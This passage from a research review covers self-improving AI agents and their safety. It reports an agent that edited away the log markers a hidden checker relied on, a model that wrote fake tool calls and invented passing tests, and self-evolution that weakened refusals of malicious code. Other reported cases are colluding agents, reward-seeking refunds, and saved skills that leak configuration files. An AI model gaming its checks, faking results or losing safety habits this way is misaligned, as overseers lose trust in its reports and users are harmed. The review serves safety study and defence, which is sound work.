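Keeping every skill made the library about a third larger and lowered performance by 0.8 to 2.5 points. The smallest libraries also did worst when nobody managed them, so neither a larger nor a smaller library is reliably better. Writing new skills more than doubled the library for household tasks but added only 0.6 points. Ge and colleagues trained each version once, and differences this small could change with another training run.

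SkillForge's records also show that useful skills can stop being useful. Of 318 retired skills, 57% had once been stable. As the agent improved through training, instructions that had helped it became restrictive. A frozen model doesn't outgrow its skills this way, but the same thing could happen when a developer replaces it with a better model. Li points out that the tools and tasks around a library also change.

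How quickly a system detects that a skill has stopped working depends on how it calculates the skill's success rate. SkillForge averages over all of a skill's uses. Suppose a skill has worked in 36 of 50 uses, or 72%, and then starts working only one time in ten. The agent would have to use it about 54 more times before its rate fell below 40%. SELM's formula gives the latest round a weight of 40%, so the same skill's rate would fall to 47% after one round and 32% after two. This removes bad skills sooner, but it can also remove a good one after two unlucky rounds.

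A growing library is also harder to search. Li reports that searching a single unsorted list by similarity gets worse somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills, depending on the study. SELM fetches three skills per task, so if its library held six slightly different skills for rewriting letters, they might take all three places and crowd out the one for formatting tables. Merging the six into one would solve this. Voyager's search rarely missed the right skill, but its library was small and came from a single game.

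None of these experiments shows performance continuing to rise as a library grows. SELM limits a library to 30 skills, and SkillForge's library for household tasks reached its limit of 100 before training ended, so these limits stopped the best versions from growing. ContinualSkillBench averages results over 100 tasks, which hides when the gains occur. The gap between agents that keep their experience and agents that start afresh should widen from the first task to the last if each skill made the next one more useful, but open early and then stay about the same if the agent was mostly learning what the grader rewarded.

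### Whether skills transfer to other kinds of work

SkillFlow requires some transfer, since an agent has to apply one workflow to different material. But Zhao and colleagues emptied the skill library after each family of tasks so that trouble finding the right skill wouldn't confound the results. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a lesson from a financial spreadsheet helps or hinders work on a medical one that follows a different workflow.

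ContinualSkillBench keeps the library for all 100 tasks in a field, and the tasks come from several sources. Guan and colleagues count that 69.5% of the tasks that could reuse an earlier core skill needed at least one. But on average, earlier tasks covered only 35.5% of the core skills a task needed, so even with a perfect library, an agent would have to work out most of them for the first time. The benchmark also never carries a library from one field to another, such as from law to finance.

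The other tests stay closer to the tasks where the skills were learned. According to Guan and colleagues, SkillLearnBench evaluates skills on further examples of the task that produced them. SELM sorts skills by category and gives the agent only those from the task's own category or a general one. This prevents skills from interfering with unrelated work, but it also keeps the agent from discovering unexpected connections between fields. The hyperagents experiment did test transfer to a new field, but it transferred a procedure for improving agents rather than a set of skills.

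Researchers could use SkillFlow's existing tasks to test whether skills transfer between task families. They would let the agent keep its library through all 20 families, repeat the run with the families in different orders, and compare the results with those of the agent that starts each family with an empty library. If the agent that keeps its library scored higher in later families, that would show that skills transfer, and lower scores would show that they interfere.

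### Who chooses what the agent learns

In all these benchmarks, people or their software choose the tasks, and SkillFlow and ContinualSkillBench also fix the order. The agent decides what to write down, when to consult it and, in some systems, what to delete. AutoSkill draws its skills from users' requests and complaints, so users unintentionally determine what it learns, such as a polished rewriting skill if they keep asking for rewrites. None of the systems has anything like Voyager's automatic curriculum, so the results cover only learning from assigned work, which is one part of self-directed learning.

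The agents in these benchmarks also receive outside feedback on their success. In SkillFlow, the agent receives a description of its mistakes after every task, and SELM accepts or rejects changes based on scores from tasks with known answers. An agent that invents its own tasks usually has to rely on a model's judgement, which Smyth and Suglia found can be unreliable on hard tasks. Faulty programs in a library could pass their mistakes on to later work, as happened in SkillFlow even with accurate feedback. The gains in these benchmarks may therefore be larger than an agent could achieve alone.

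An agent that chooses its own tasks could practise what it is ready for, as Voyager did, while a fixed sequence may move on too quickly or repeat what the agent already knows. SkillFlow could be used to measure the effect of choosing the task order separately from the effect of judging one's own success. One group of agents would choose the order of tasks within each family and still receive accurate feedback. Another would follow the fixed order but judge for itself whether each attempt had worked.

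## Experiments in which agents train their own weights on tasks they set

Saving a skill file doesn't change an agent's underlying model. In some recent experiments, the model trains on material it produced, so its weights change. This is closer to how a brain learns, because the learner itself changes, as Byrnes requires of real continual learning. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as a slower but more stable way to consolidate what an agent learns, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse.

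### Models that write their own study material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) presents SEAL, a system in which people supply the task and the model writes its own training material. This material, called a self-edit, consists of training examples and settings for the training run. A fixed program uses it to train a copy of the model. If the updated copy answers a test question correctly, SEAL reinforces the self-edit, so the model gradually learns to write more useful material.

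One test used a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 and puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model practised on 11 puzzles, then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. It solved the puzzle after 72.5% of these self-edits, compared with 20% before it had practised writing them, corresponding to 29 and 8 successes in 40 attempts. With no update, it solved none. The researchers had kept only puzzles that the model could solve after training with the best settings, so its success rate on unselected puzzles would be lower.

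A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system (*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, 2026), but SEAL lets the model choose only the training data and settings. People fix the algorithm that turns these into new weights.

Another method, *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), aims to turn a document into a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that developers can add to a frozen model and later remove. The goal is for the model to "instantly internalize contexts". In the information theory test proposed earlier for talkie, researchers could use this method to supply the textbook as a LoRA instead of training the model further on it.

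Some developers update a model's weights while their product is in use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on data from real coding sessions, with updates as often as every five hours. Cursor's staff run this training, so the agent isn't directing its own learning. Most developers don't train automatically on their agents' activity, because the right training signal is often unclear and careless updates can damage existing abilities. One method for reducing this damage, sparse memory finetuning, changes only the memory slots that respond most strongly to the new material.

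### A model that sets itself programming puzzles

SEAL's model works on tasks that people chose. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model invent the tasks as well. In its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, one model both proposes programming puzzles and solves them. Python runs the programs to check the answers.

Every puzzle is based on a program, an input and an output. In one of the paper's examples, the program replaces each number in a list (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0 and 4 stays the same) and adds up the results. For the list [1, 2, 3], it returns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the list and must predict the output, 4. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and must find any input that produces 4, such as [1, 2, 3] or [4]. In an induction task, it gets some inputs and outputs with a short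 description and must write a program that also works on inputs it wasn't given.

To create a deduction or abduction task, the proposer reads six earlier examples and tries to write one that differs from them. Python runs the new program and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different results on two runs. If the program passes, its output becomes the correct answer, so the proposer doesn't need to supply it. The solver attempts the task, and reinforcement learning adjusts the shared weights, rewarding the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks of suitable difficulty.

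Zhao and colleagues started the process from a single program that returns its input unchanged. They call this learning from zero data, but their starting models had already trained on a great deal of human text and code. By contrast, Byrnes's example, AlphaZero, learned chess from random weights.

### What makes a task worth setting

The system estimates a task's difficulty by having the solver try it eight times. If $s$ is the share of tries that succeed, the proposer's reward is

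$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as a measure of how much the model would improve by training on the task, but the formula uses only the current solve rate, $s$. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the solver's expected error is $1-s$. The proposer's reward is therefore the same as the prediction-error form of curiosity, except that it is zero for tasks the solver never solves. A reward for learning progress would instead measure how much the solve rate rises after practice.

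Three invented tasks illustrate the difference. In the first, a program scrambles a number over hundreds of steps and returns the remainder when the result is divided by eight. The solver loses track of the number and guesses.

| Task | Solved before practice | Solved after practice | Proposer's reward | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled number | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Program with nested loops | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
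| Short sorting program | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The proposer gets the highest reward for the scrambled number, even though the solver learns nothing from it. The coin in the toy example of curiosity poses the same problem.

The zero rule gives some protection, because a solver that succeeds one time in eight fails all eight tries 34% of the time, and the proposer then gets nothing. If the solver's chance of success is $p$, the average reward is $1-p-(1-p)^8$, which is 0.531 for the scrambled number and 0.496 for the nested loops. The proposer still earns more for the scrambled number, but the rule makes the difference much smaller. The average reward peaks at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about one time in four.

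Measuring learning progress directly would take a lot of compute, because the system would have to train on a task and then retest the solver. Each update also combines lessons from many tasks, so it would be hard to tell which of them had helped.

### What the puzzles taught

The table shows average scores on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks before and after this training, and the gain in each subject.

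| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in coding | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

All the puzzles were about Python programs, yet every model improved more in mathematics than in coding. A skill file about Python would probably not have this effect, so the result is good evidence that training a model's weights on one subject can improve its performance in others.

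These gains are weaker evidence that the models acquired new abilities, because models that have had only their first stage of training often have abilities their answers don't show. The general Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights rose from 39.8 to 46.8 after training on puzzles it set itself, but a version that Qwen's developers had already released, trained to follow instructions, scored 46.7. The puzzles may have mostly taught the model to use abilities it already had.

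Training on self-set tasks worked about as well as training on human-curated ones. Starting from the coding model with 7 billion weights, the Absolute Zero Reasoner scored 50.4, while two systems that trained the same model on 22,000 human-curated coding problems scored 42.4 and 44.3. With the general model, training on self-set puzzles gave 46.8, while training on 57,000 human-curated problems gave 48.6. Human-curated problems also did slightly better with Llama.

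Some abilities got worse. The general Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights saw its score fall from 78.0% to 70.7% on the coding benchmark HumanEval+, a loss of about 12 of the benchmark's 164 problems, while its score on another coding benchmark rose from 21.7% to 35.2%. The model may have lost some skill, or the way it writes answers may have changed to suit one test and not the other.

Training the proposer made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and let the proposer just follow its prompt, the general 7-billion-parameter model still scored 45.4, so most of the seven-point gain didn't depend on the reward for good tasks. When the proposer no longer saw earlier examples, the score was 43.8. Like Voyager, the system benefited more from seeing a record of past tasks than from any signal resembling curiosity. Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding the proposer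 for unusual programs and for rare inputs and outputs, but neither made a significant difference.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make the tasks build on one another by requiring some new programs to call earlier ones. The model often wrote a program that simply returned the earlier program's result. This satisfied the requirement but made the puzzle no harder, so they dropped the idea. Their system does improve with practice, but this attempt failed to make its tasks accumulate as the concepts in Byrnes's tower would.

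### Training without a checker

Python can check programs, but most subjects have no comparable checker. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without one, on mathematics questions the model sets itself. Huang and colleagues make two copies of the model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. In each round they train the Challenger, which then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which the system treats as correct. Huang and colleagues keep only the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, then train the Solver to give the label.

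If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward for a question is

$$r_{\text{uncertainty}}=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

The Challenger's reward is 1 if five of ten answers match, 0.6 if three or seven do, and 0 if all ten do. The Challenger loses some of this reward if it writes many similar questions. Huang and colleagues justify the formula by citing a mathematical result that the distance between a learner's present behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at least proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's chance of success. The value of $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half.

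However, how often the Solver agrees with itself can differ from how often it is right. Suppose it answers one question ten times, giving the correct answer, 12, five times and scattered answers the other five. On another question, it gives the wrong answer, 15, five times out of ten and the correct answer, 20, three times. The Challenger earns the full reward for both questions, and both go into the training set. Training on the first makes the Solver more likely to answer correctly, but training on the second makes it more likely to answer 15 and less likely to answer 20.

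*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) applies the same framework to models that answer questions about images. It argues that this reward captures only how confused the solver is, not whether a question would make it better at using tools. If so, the reward doesn't measure learning progress either.

Even so, the method worked for a while. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights raised its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.57 to 49.93 in three rounds. The same model averaged 50.55 when trained on a human-labelled dataset, so its own questions and votes were nearly as useful as that data. With an untrained Challenger, the score was 45.01, which suggests that choosing the right questions mattered more here than in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Although the training was on mathematics, scores on general reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 26.34 to 31.15.

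### Byrnes's prediction of decline

In an online discussion, Byrnes considered a model that thinks for a while, writes down its conclusions and then trains on them. He expected this to work a little at first but to make the model worse in the long run, because some conclusions would be wrong and training would entrench them. The model would then be confident in its wrong ideas and make more mistakes because of them.

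He and another participant also worked out what happens when a model trains on its own raw output, without any thinking step. If the samples come from the model's normal distribution, ideal training changes nothing, because the model already predicts its own output as well as possible. At a lower temperature, which favours the most likely output, the model grows more certain of whatever it already preferred. Suppose it gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the samples contain A 69% of the time. If the model trains until it matches them and then repeats the process, A's share rises to 84% and then to 96%, whether or not A is right. R-Zero's majority vote also tends to reinforce the answer the model already prefers.

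Huang and colleagues ran their system for a fourth round and also tried a version in which a single model both wrote and answered the questions. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score, which started at 42.6, and the share of labels judged correct by another language model, Google's Gemini.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
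|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

The results broadly match Byrnes's prediction, in that the model improves at first, its labels get worse, and its scores eventually fall. The single model starts to decline one round after its first gains, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. In a separate check with GPT-4o as the judge, the share of correct labels was higher but also fell, from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

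The details fit less well. Labels became less accurate partly because the questions got harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. Label accuracy also doesn't predict when the decline starts. A model with 600 million weights began to get worse after one round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while a model with 4 billion weights was still improving in the third round with 49% correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels aren't the only cause. They suggest model collapse as another cause, in which a model that trains only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its biases. That is close to what Byrnes described, but they didn't measure it directly.

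The fourth-round model was still better than the starting model, and four rounds are too few to show whether performance would eventually have fallen below the starting level. The results support Byrnes's expectation of an early gain and a later decline, but they don't establish that locked-in mistakes caused the decline.

R-Zero's filter could make such mistakes permanent. It keeps only questions on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, so once the Solver gives the same wrong answer eight times, the question drops out of training. After that, only training on other questions could correct the answer, and only by chance.

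Researchers could test Byrnes's explanation with a fixed set of questions that have known answers and that the untrained Solver usually gets wrong. After each round, they would count how often the Solver repeats its original mistakes. If Byrnes is right, it should repeat them more often even as its average score rises. They could also run the same system on Python puzzles twice, once with labels from the Solver's votes and once with labels from running the program. If only the first version declined, the missing checker would be the cause.

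The Absolute Zero Reasoner can't settle the question, because Python supplies the correct answers and Byrnes already accepts that self-training can work with a perfect checker. It trained for 500 steps, compared with 60 for the Solver over R-Zero's four rounds, and Zhao and colleagues report no comparable collapse. But the two systems use different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

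R-Zero also relied on outside information to decide when to stop. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked in the third round, with its score of 49.93, and Huang and colleagues could tell only because they had benchmarks with known answers. A system training on its own would have had no evidence that the fourth round made it worse.

### Subjects without countable answers

R-Zero shows that a model can improve for a few rounds with no outside checker in its training loop. But its method labels each question by a vote among the model's own answers, which works for mathematics because the answers are short and either match or don't. Ten essays on the same subject would all differ, so a vote could not produce a label. Huang and colleagues accept that their method does not yet work for creative writing or open-ended conversation.

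In several later systems, the learner may set its own tasks but still learns what is correct partly from documents or another model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching. Its proposer writes questions whose answers the search environment can support, and the proposer's reward for simple questions falls as the solver improves. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) uses a fixed teacher model and turns the solver's failed attempts into new problems.

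*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) drops Challenger training and uses an unchanged generator to write the tasks. The Solver's pooled answers supply the labels. This makes the system simpler, but each new Solver labels the questions for the next round, so a mistake shared across its answers can still carry over.

*J-Zero* (2026) is the most direct attempt to do without countable answers. It trains a judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver, both in subjects where a program can verify answers and in subjects where it can't. Training the judge addresses a weakness of the earlier retraining example, in which persuasive mistakes took over because the judge never improved. It also comes closer to Byrnes's idea of discernment, which improves with use.

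The judge in *J-Zero* learns from predefined preference pairs, so the designers still decide in advance which kinds of answer count as better. If their choice is sound, the judge may learn to recognise good work that no program could check. If it is wrong in some cases, the judge could learn to reward mistakes that the Solver learns to make, and the system's own scores would rise. Researchers could check for this by having human experts compare answers from successive rounds without knowing which round each came from, in a subject such as law where the experts can give reasons for their preferences.

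## Safety experiments on agents that change themselves

An agent can become less safe even as it solves more tasks, and a benchmark that counts solved tasks will not measure that decline. Some researchers have therefore tested whether agents still refuse harmful requests, protect private data and earn their scores honestly after changing their own code, notes or weights.

### A version that raised its score without fixing the fault

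Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which rewrites its agents' code and archives the versions, to try to fix a fault in its language model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and described what each one checked, although no test had run.

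To detect faked tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that faked a call would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program looked for them. Each agent worked on three programming tasks and could score two points on each, one for having no faked calls and one for using tools in all its calls to the model. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents, because agents that could see it gamed the score more often.

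Over 150 iterations, the DGM produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without evading the checker, after changes that included better logging and code that removed faked tool calls from the text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still faked tool calls. Its code no longer added the markers to the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker could not detect the faked calls.

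A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. It is unclear from the code whether the model meant to defeat the checker, but the DGM would favour such a change either way. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of edits happen to disable the checker and 0.5% fix the fault. Over 150 edits, there is a 95% chance that at least one disables the checker and a 53% chance that at least one fixes the fault. Both kinds of edit produce agents with top marks, which the DGM is more likely to build on.

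Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking and connect it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system that keeps whatever raises its score will tend to find changes to the measurement as well as to the thing measured, if it can alter both. Hiding the checker wasn't enough here because the checker relied on a log that the agent's own code wrote. A program that the agent couldn't alter could have recorded the tool calls instead.

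The experiment ran under the same safeguards as the rest of the project. The agents worked in isolated sandboxes with time limits and little network access, and could modify only their own Python code. People monitored the changes, and the archive recorded each agent's parent version, so Zhang and colleagues could trace the perfect score to a particular edit. They never used the agents in real software development, and they report no evidence of malicious behaviour.

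### Four routes by which agents became less safe

Agent 114 cheated on a test, but an agent can also lose a good habit while passing its tests without cheating. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution and look for it in the model's weights, the agent's memory, its tools, and its workflow, meaning the order in which it generates, checks and combines answers. They mostly tested systems that other researchers had built to improve performance.

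The table gives one result for each of three routes. "Fix" refers to a simple remedy that Shao and colleagues tried afterwards, either further safety training (for the weights) or an added instruction (for the other two routes).

| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After | With fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero Reasoner, 7 billion weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
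| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | AFlow, a workflow optimiser | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The Absolute Zero Reasoner trains on Python puzzles it sets itself, and Shao and colleagues found that its safety fell even though the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Safety fell more in versions built on coding models. Out of 160 requests for malicious code, the smaller coding model refused 50 before training and one afterwards, while the larger one refused 52 before and eight afterwards. Repeated rewards for producing working programs might teach a model to answer every request with a program.

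It is less clear that self-direction caused the decline in safety, because other researchers have weakened models' safety by training them further on harmless data that people chose. Shao and colleagues would have needed a comparison model, trained for as long on human-written puzzles, to separate the effect of self-set tasks from the effect of further training.

They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains mainly on its own recent failures. After this training, the share of risky tasks it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, and on tasks with phishing websites it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The agent had previously refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after training it edited the video. However, unsafe behaviour fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots.

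SE-Agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarised the strategies that worked, without any change to its weights. With these summaries in its context, its refusals of malicious requests fell from 159 out of 160 to 87, and successful attacks rose from one to 33. In the other 40 cases it neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack. Something specific in the summaries may have made the model more compliant, or any long text about programming might have had the same effect. A control with equally long but unrelated notes would help distinguish these explanations.

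Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions recovered only part of the loss.

In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote past experiences by hand and gave them to seven leading models as memories. The models often copied whatever had earned high ratings before, even when it was wrong for the new case. For example, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Several top models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of the 40 cases, and none did so without the memories. The cases were designed to elicit this behavior, so the figure shows how easily experience can mislead the models but gives little idea of how often it would in practice.

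In a longer simulation, a customer service agent collected its own experience over 100 rounds. It behaved stably until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

For tools, Shao and colleagues gave each agent two similar jobs. On the first, such as unpacking an archive file, the agent could write a tool and save it. On the second, a careless tool would do damage, for instance because the archive contained a path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second jobs on average, ranging from 56% to 76%. No agent did the second job without a saved tool, so there is no baseline for measuring the effect of saving tools. A model that writes insecure code might have written it afresh for the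 second job. But a careless tool, once saved, can cause harm again later.

Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the time. An instruction to check for safety beforehand raised this to 69.0%.

The workflow result may have a simple cause. AFlow's search for better programming performance ended with a workflow that generates three answers separately and has a model pick the best. If the final step picks any program over a refusal, the system refuses a malicious request only when all three attempts do. At a refusal rate of 36.3% per attempt, three independent attempts would all refuse 4.8% of the time (0.363 cubed), close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match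 may be partly luck. But asking three times and keeping the most complete answer is an ordinary way to improve performance and doesn't look dangerous.

### How rewards wear down trained habits

Shao and colleagues mostly compared agents before and after a long process. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) followed the change step by step in small artificial settings. Their title, *Alignment Tipping Process*, refers to the shift from behaviour that training instilled to behaviour that recent rewards favour.

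In one setting, a model solves mathematics problems and can either reason directly, with a penalty of 0.2, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. The reward for a right answer is 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. On an easy problem that the model can solve either way, the net reward is 1.0 for direct reasoning and 0.5 for the tool. On a hard problem, the tool has the higher expected net reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points (the extra penalty of 0.5 divided by the reward of 5.0).

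Each model first worked through up to five easy problems, then got hard ones with the record of its earlier choices and rewards still in its context. Two versions of the small Qwen3 model had already been trained to use the tool when appropriate, one with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, no history | After five easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems, no history | After five easy problems |
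|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The trained versions started ahead of the untrained model and finished slightly behind it. The percentages fit a test of 157 problems, so the final gap between the DPO version and the untrained model is only two problems. The fall in tool use is much larger and appears in every model. The models learned to skip the tool on easy problems, which was sensible, but then also skipped it on problems where they should have used it. "Loss of alignment" seems a strong term for no longer using a calculator, but an agent could unlearn a safety check in the same way if the check took effort and the agent had so far met only harmless cases.

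Han and colleagues' second setting is better described as a tipping game, in which eight agents repeatedly decide whether to collude. If the number of colluders reaches a set threshold, each colluder's capital grows by 20%. If it doesn't, each colluder loses 20%, while the others' capital stays the same. An agent that cares only about the average result should therefore collude whenever it thinks the chance of reaching the threshold is above one half.

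With a threshold of four, the untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion lowered the rate to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the rate rose again over three rounds when the threshold was two or four. With a threshold of six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often died out. In one game with GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. One agent's reasoning in the second round referred to the five that had already colluded.

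Safety training held up better in a third setting, where groups of agents bargained over a number and each agent was supposed to push it up or down. The DPO-trained agents committed few violations in all six rounds, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1 mini committed more over time. Safety training can evidently survive some experience. Whether it does may depend on how directly the new rewards contradict it, and they contradicted it much more directly in the collusion game.

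Han and colleagues never changed the models' weights after the initial training. The drift was entirely in the context, so clearing the history would have undone it.

### From unsafe experience to unsafe skills

Clearing an agent's history doesn't remove an unsafe procedure it has already saved as a skill. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Practice Makes Unsafe* by wiping everything except the skill library between tasks. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to a team server, and to save the procedure as the standard. Many tasks later, in a different session, a user asks only for the standard scripts. The agent finds the skill and sends the files again, although the new request doesn't mention sending them.

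The experiment used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates blocks of three malicious tasks with blocks of three related harmless ones, and ends with three harmless tasks in a fresh session. In a preliminary check, an agent with an empty library did all the harmless tasks safely, so the library is the likely source of any later harm.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agents and six ways of updating skills. The agent saved unsafe skills in all 21, and in 15 the harm reached the fresh session. Skill updating raised performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but also raised the agents' success at malicious tasks in 17. A library manager that scores skills by task success, as SELM does, could therefore favor updates that cause harm.

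The result depends on an attacker who controls nine of the 21 tasks, far more exposure than most agents would get. All four agents ran on MiniMax M2.7, so the experiment tests several scaffolds but only one model.

Mao and colleagues' countermeasure, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the agent saves it and again when a later task retrieves it. One model marks unsafe passages and gives the skill a risk score. A second model can delete or narrow those passages but cannot add text, so that the repair doesn't introduce new faults. Retrieval favours useful skills with low risk, and the system retires a skill after enough harmful outcomes. In tests with one agent, harm in the fresh session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, and retrieval of unsafe skills fell from 35.3% to 8.7%.

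Later tasks needed some of the deleted passages. A second version accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. It lowered harm by 16 points and kept performance within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) involves no attacker. The agent is a personal assistant for a fictional user with linked emails, calendars, health records and finances. It does five ordinary tasks and may update its instructions, memory or skills in response to feedback. Das and colleagues then switch off updating and give it five more tasks that it could complete safely. Preparing for a medical appointment, for example, may require combining a calendar entry with an insurance record, but an employer who asks about the same day has no right to the medical details.

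Each agent has a twin that does the same tasks without updating itself. Updating raised the task completion rate in all but one comparison, but it also led to safety failures with all three models and all three kinds of update. The twins stayed safe, though this is partly a result of the design, in which an automated search rewrites the tasks up to five times to find cases where the updated agent fails and its twin doesn't. Such a search can show that harmless work sometimes produces an unsafe agent, but it can't estimate how often this would happen to an ordinary user.

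### Whether people can read and undo the changes

In most of these experiments, the changes that caused trouble were in plain text or code, which a person can read and delete. The DGM's archive also records every version's ancestry, so people can find the edit that introduced a fault and the descendants that inherited it. Changes to weights can't be read or traced in this way.

Undoing an agent's changes to itself is less of a problem than it may seem. A developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can restore them at any time, but this discards everything the model has learned since. With a skill library, the developer can delete individual skills instead, but other skills may call the deleted ones, and deletion won't recover data that the agent has already sent out.

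A reviewer can also read a change without foreseeing its effects. AFlow's final workflow looked harmless to Shao and colleagues, and they needed a detailed analysis to learn why it made the system less safe. Agent 114's edit looked like tidying. The service agent's memory of the refund was presumably accurate, and the harm came from the rule the agent drew from it. A reviewer who checked each item for malicious content could have approved all three.

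Large skill collections also take a long time to review. At five minutes per skill, a person could review SELM's maximum of 30 skills in two and a half hours, and AutoSkill's 1,858 skills in about four working weeks. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assembled a collection of more than a million open-source skills, which would take one person about 42 years of full-time work to review. Nobody needs to review all of these before using a few, but an agent that searches such a collection may retrieve a skill that no one has checked.

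Skills can also be harmful in combination. One group of Mao and colleagues' test sequences involves a chain of skills that collects, processes and sends data, although a harmless task needs only part of the chain. A library of 30 skills has 435 possible pairs, and one of 1,858 has about 1.7 million. Skills also change, and the rewriting skill in AutoSkill did so 34 times.

Automatic gates can handle this volume, but they have to check whether a skill is safe as well as whether it works. Liu and colleagues' method lets a task change the library only if part of the task succeeded and yielded a reusable discovery. An unsafe procedure that works meets both conditions. Mao and colleagues tested this method and AutoSkill, among others, and both saved unsafe skills with every agent.

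Repeated runs also differ. Das and colleagues note that the same task can lead an agent to make the update they were looking for, a different update or none at all. Shao and colleagues' service agent might never have started giving refunds if one unreasonable customer had given it a low rating. Earlier repetitions of the DGM produced similar benchmark scores, but agents with similar scores can behave quite differently.

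Testing one copy of a self-changing agent is therefore weak evidence about another copy that has had different experiences. If a developer let 20 copies learn separately and none became unsafe, the true failure rate could still be 14%, because at that rate all 20 copies would stay safe about 5% of the time. Das and colleagues' paired design could measure the rate directly if researchers fixed the tasks in advance without searching for failures, ran many copies through them, and reported the spread in safety as well as the average.

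### Proposals for keeping self-changing systems safe

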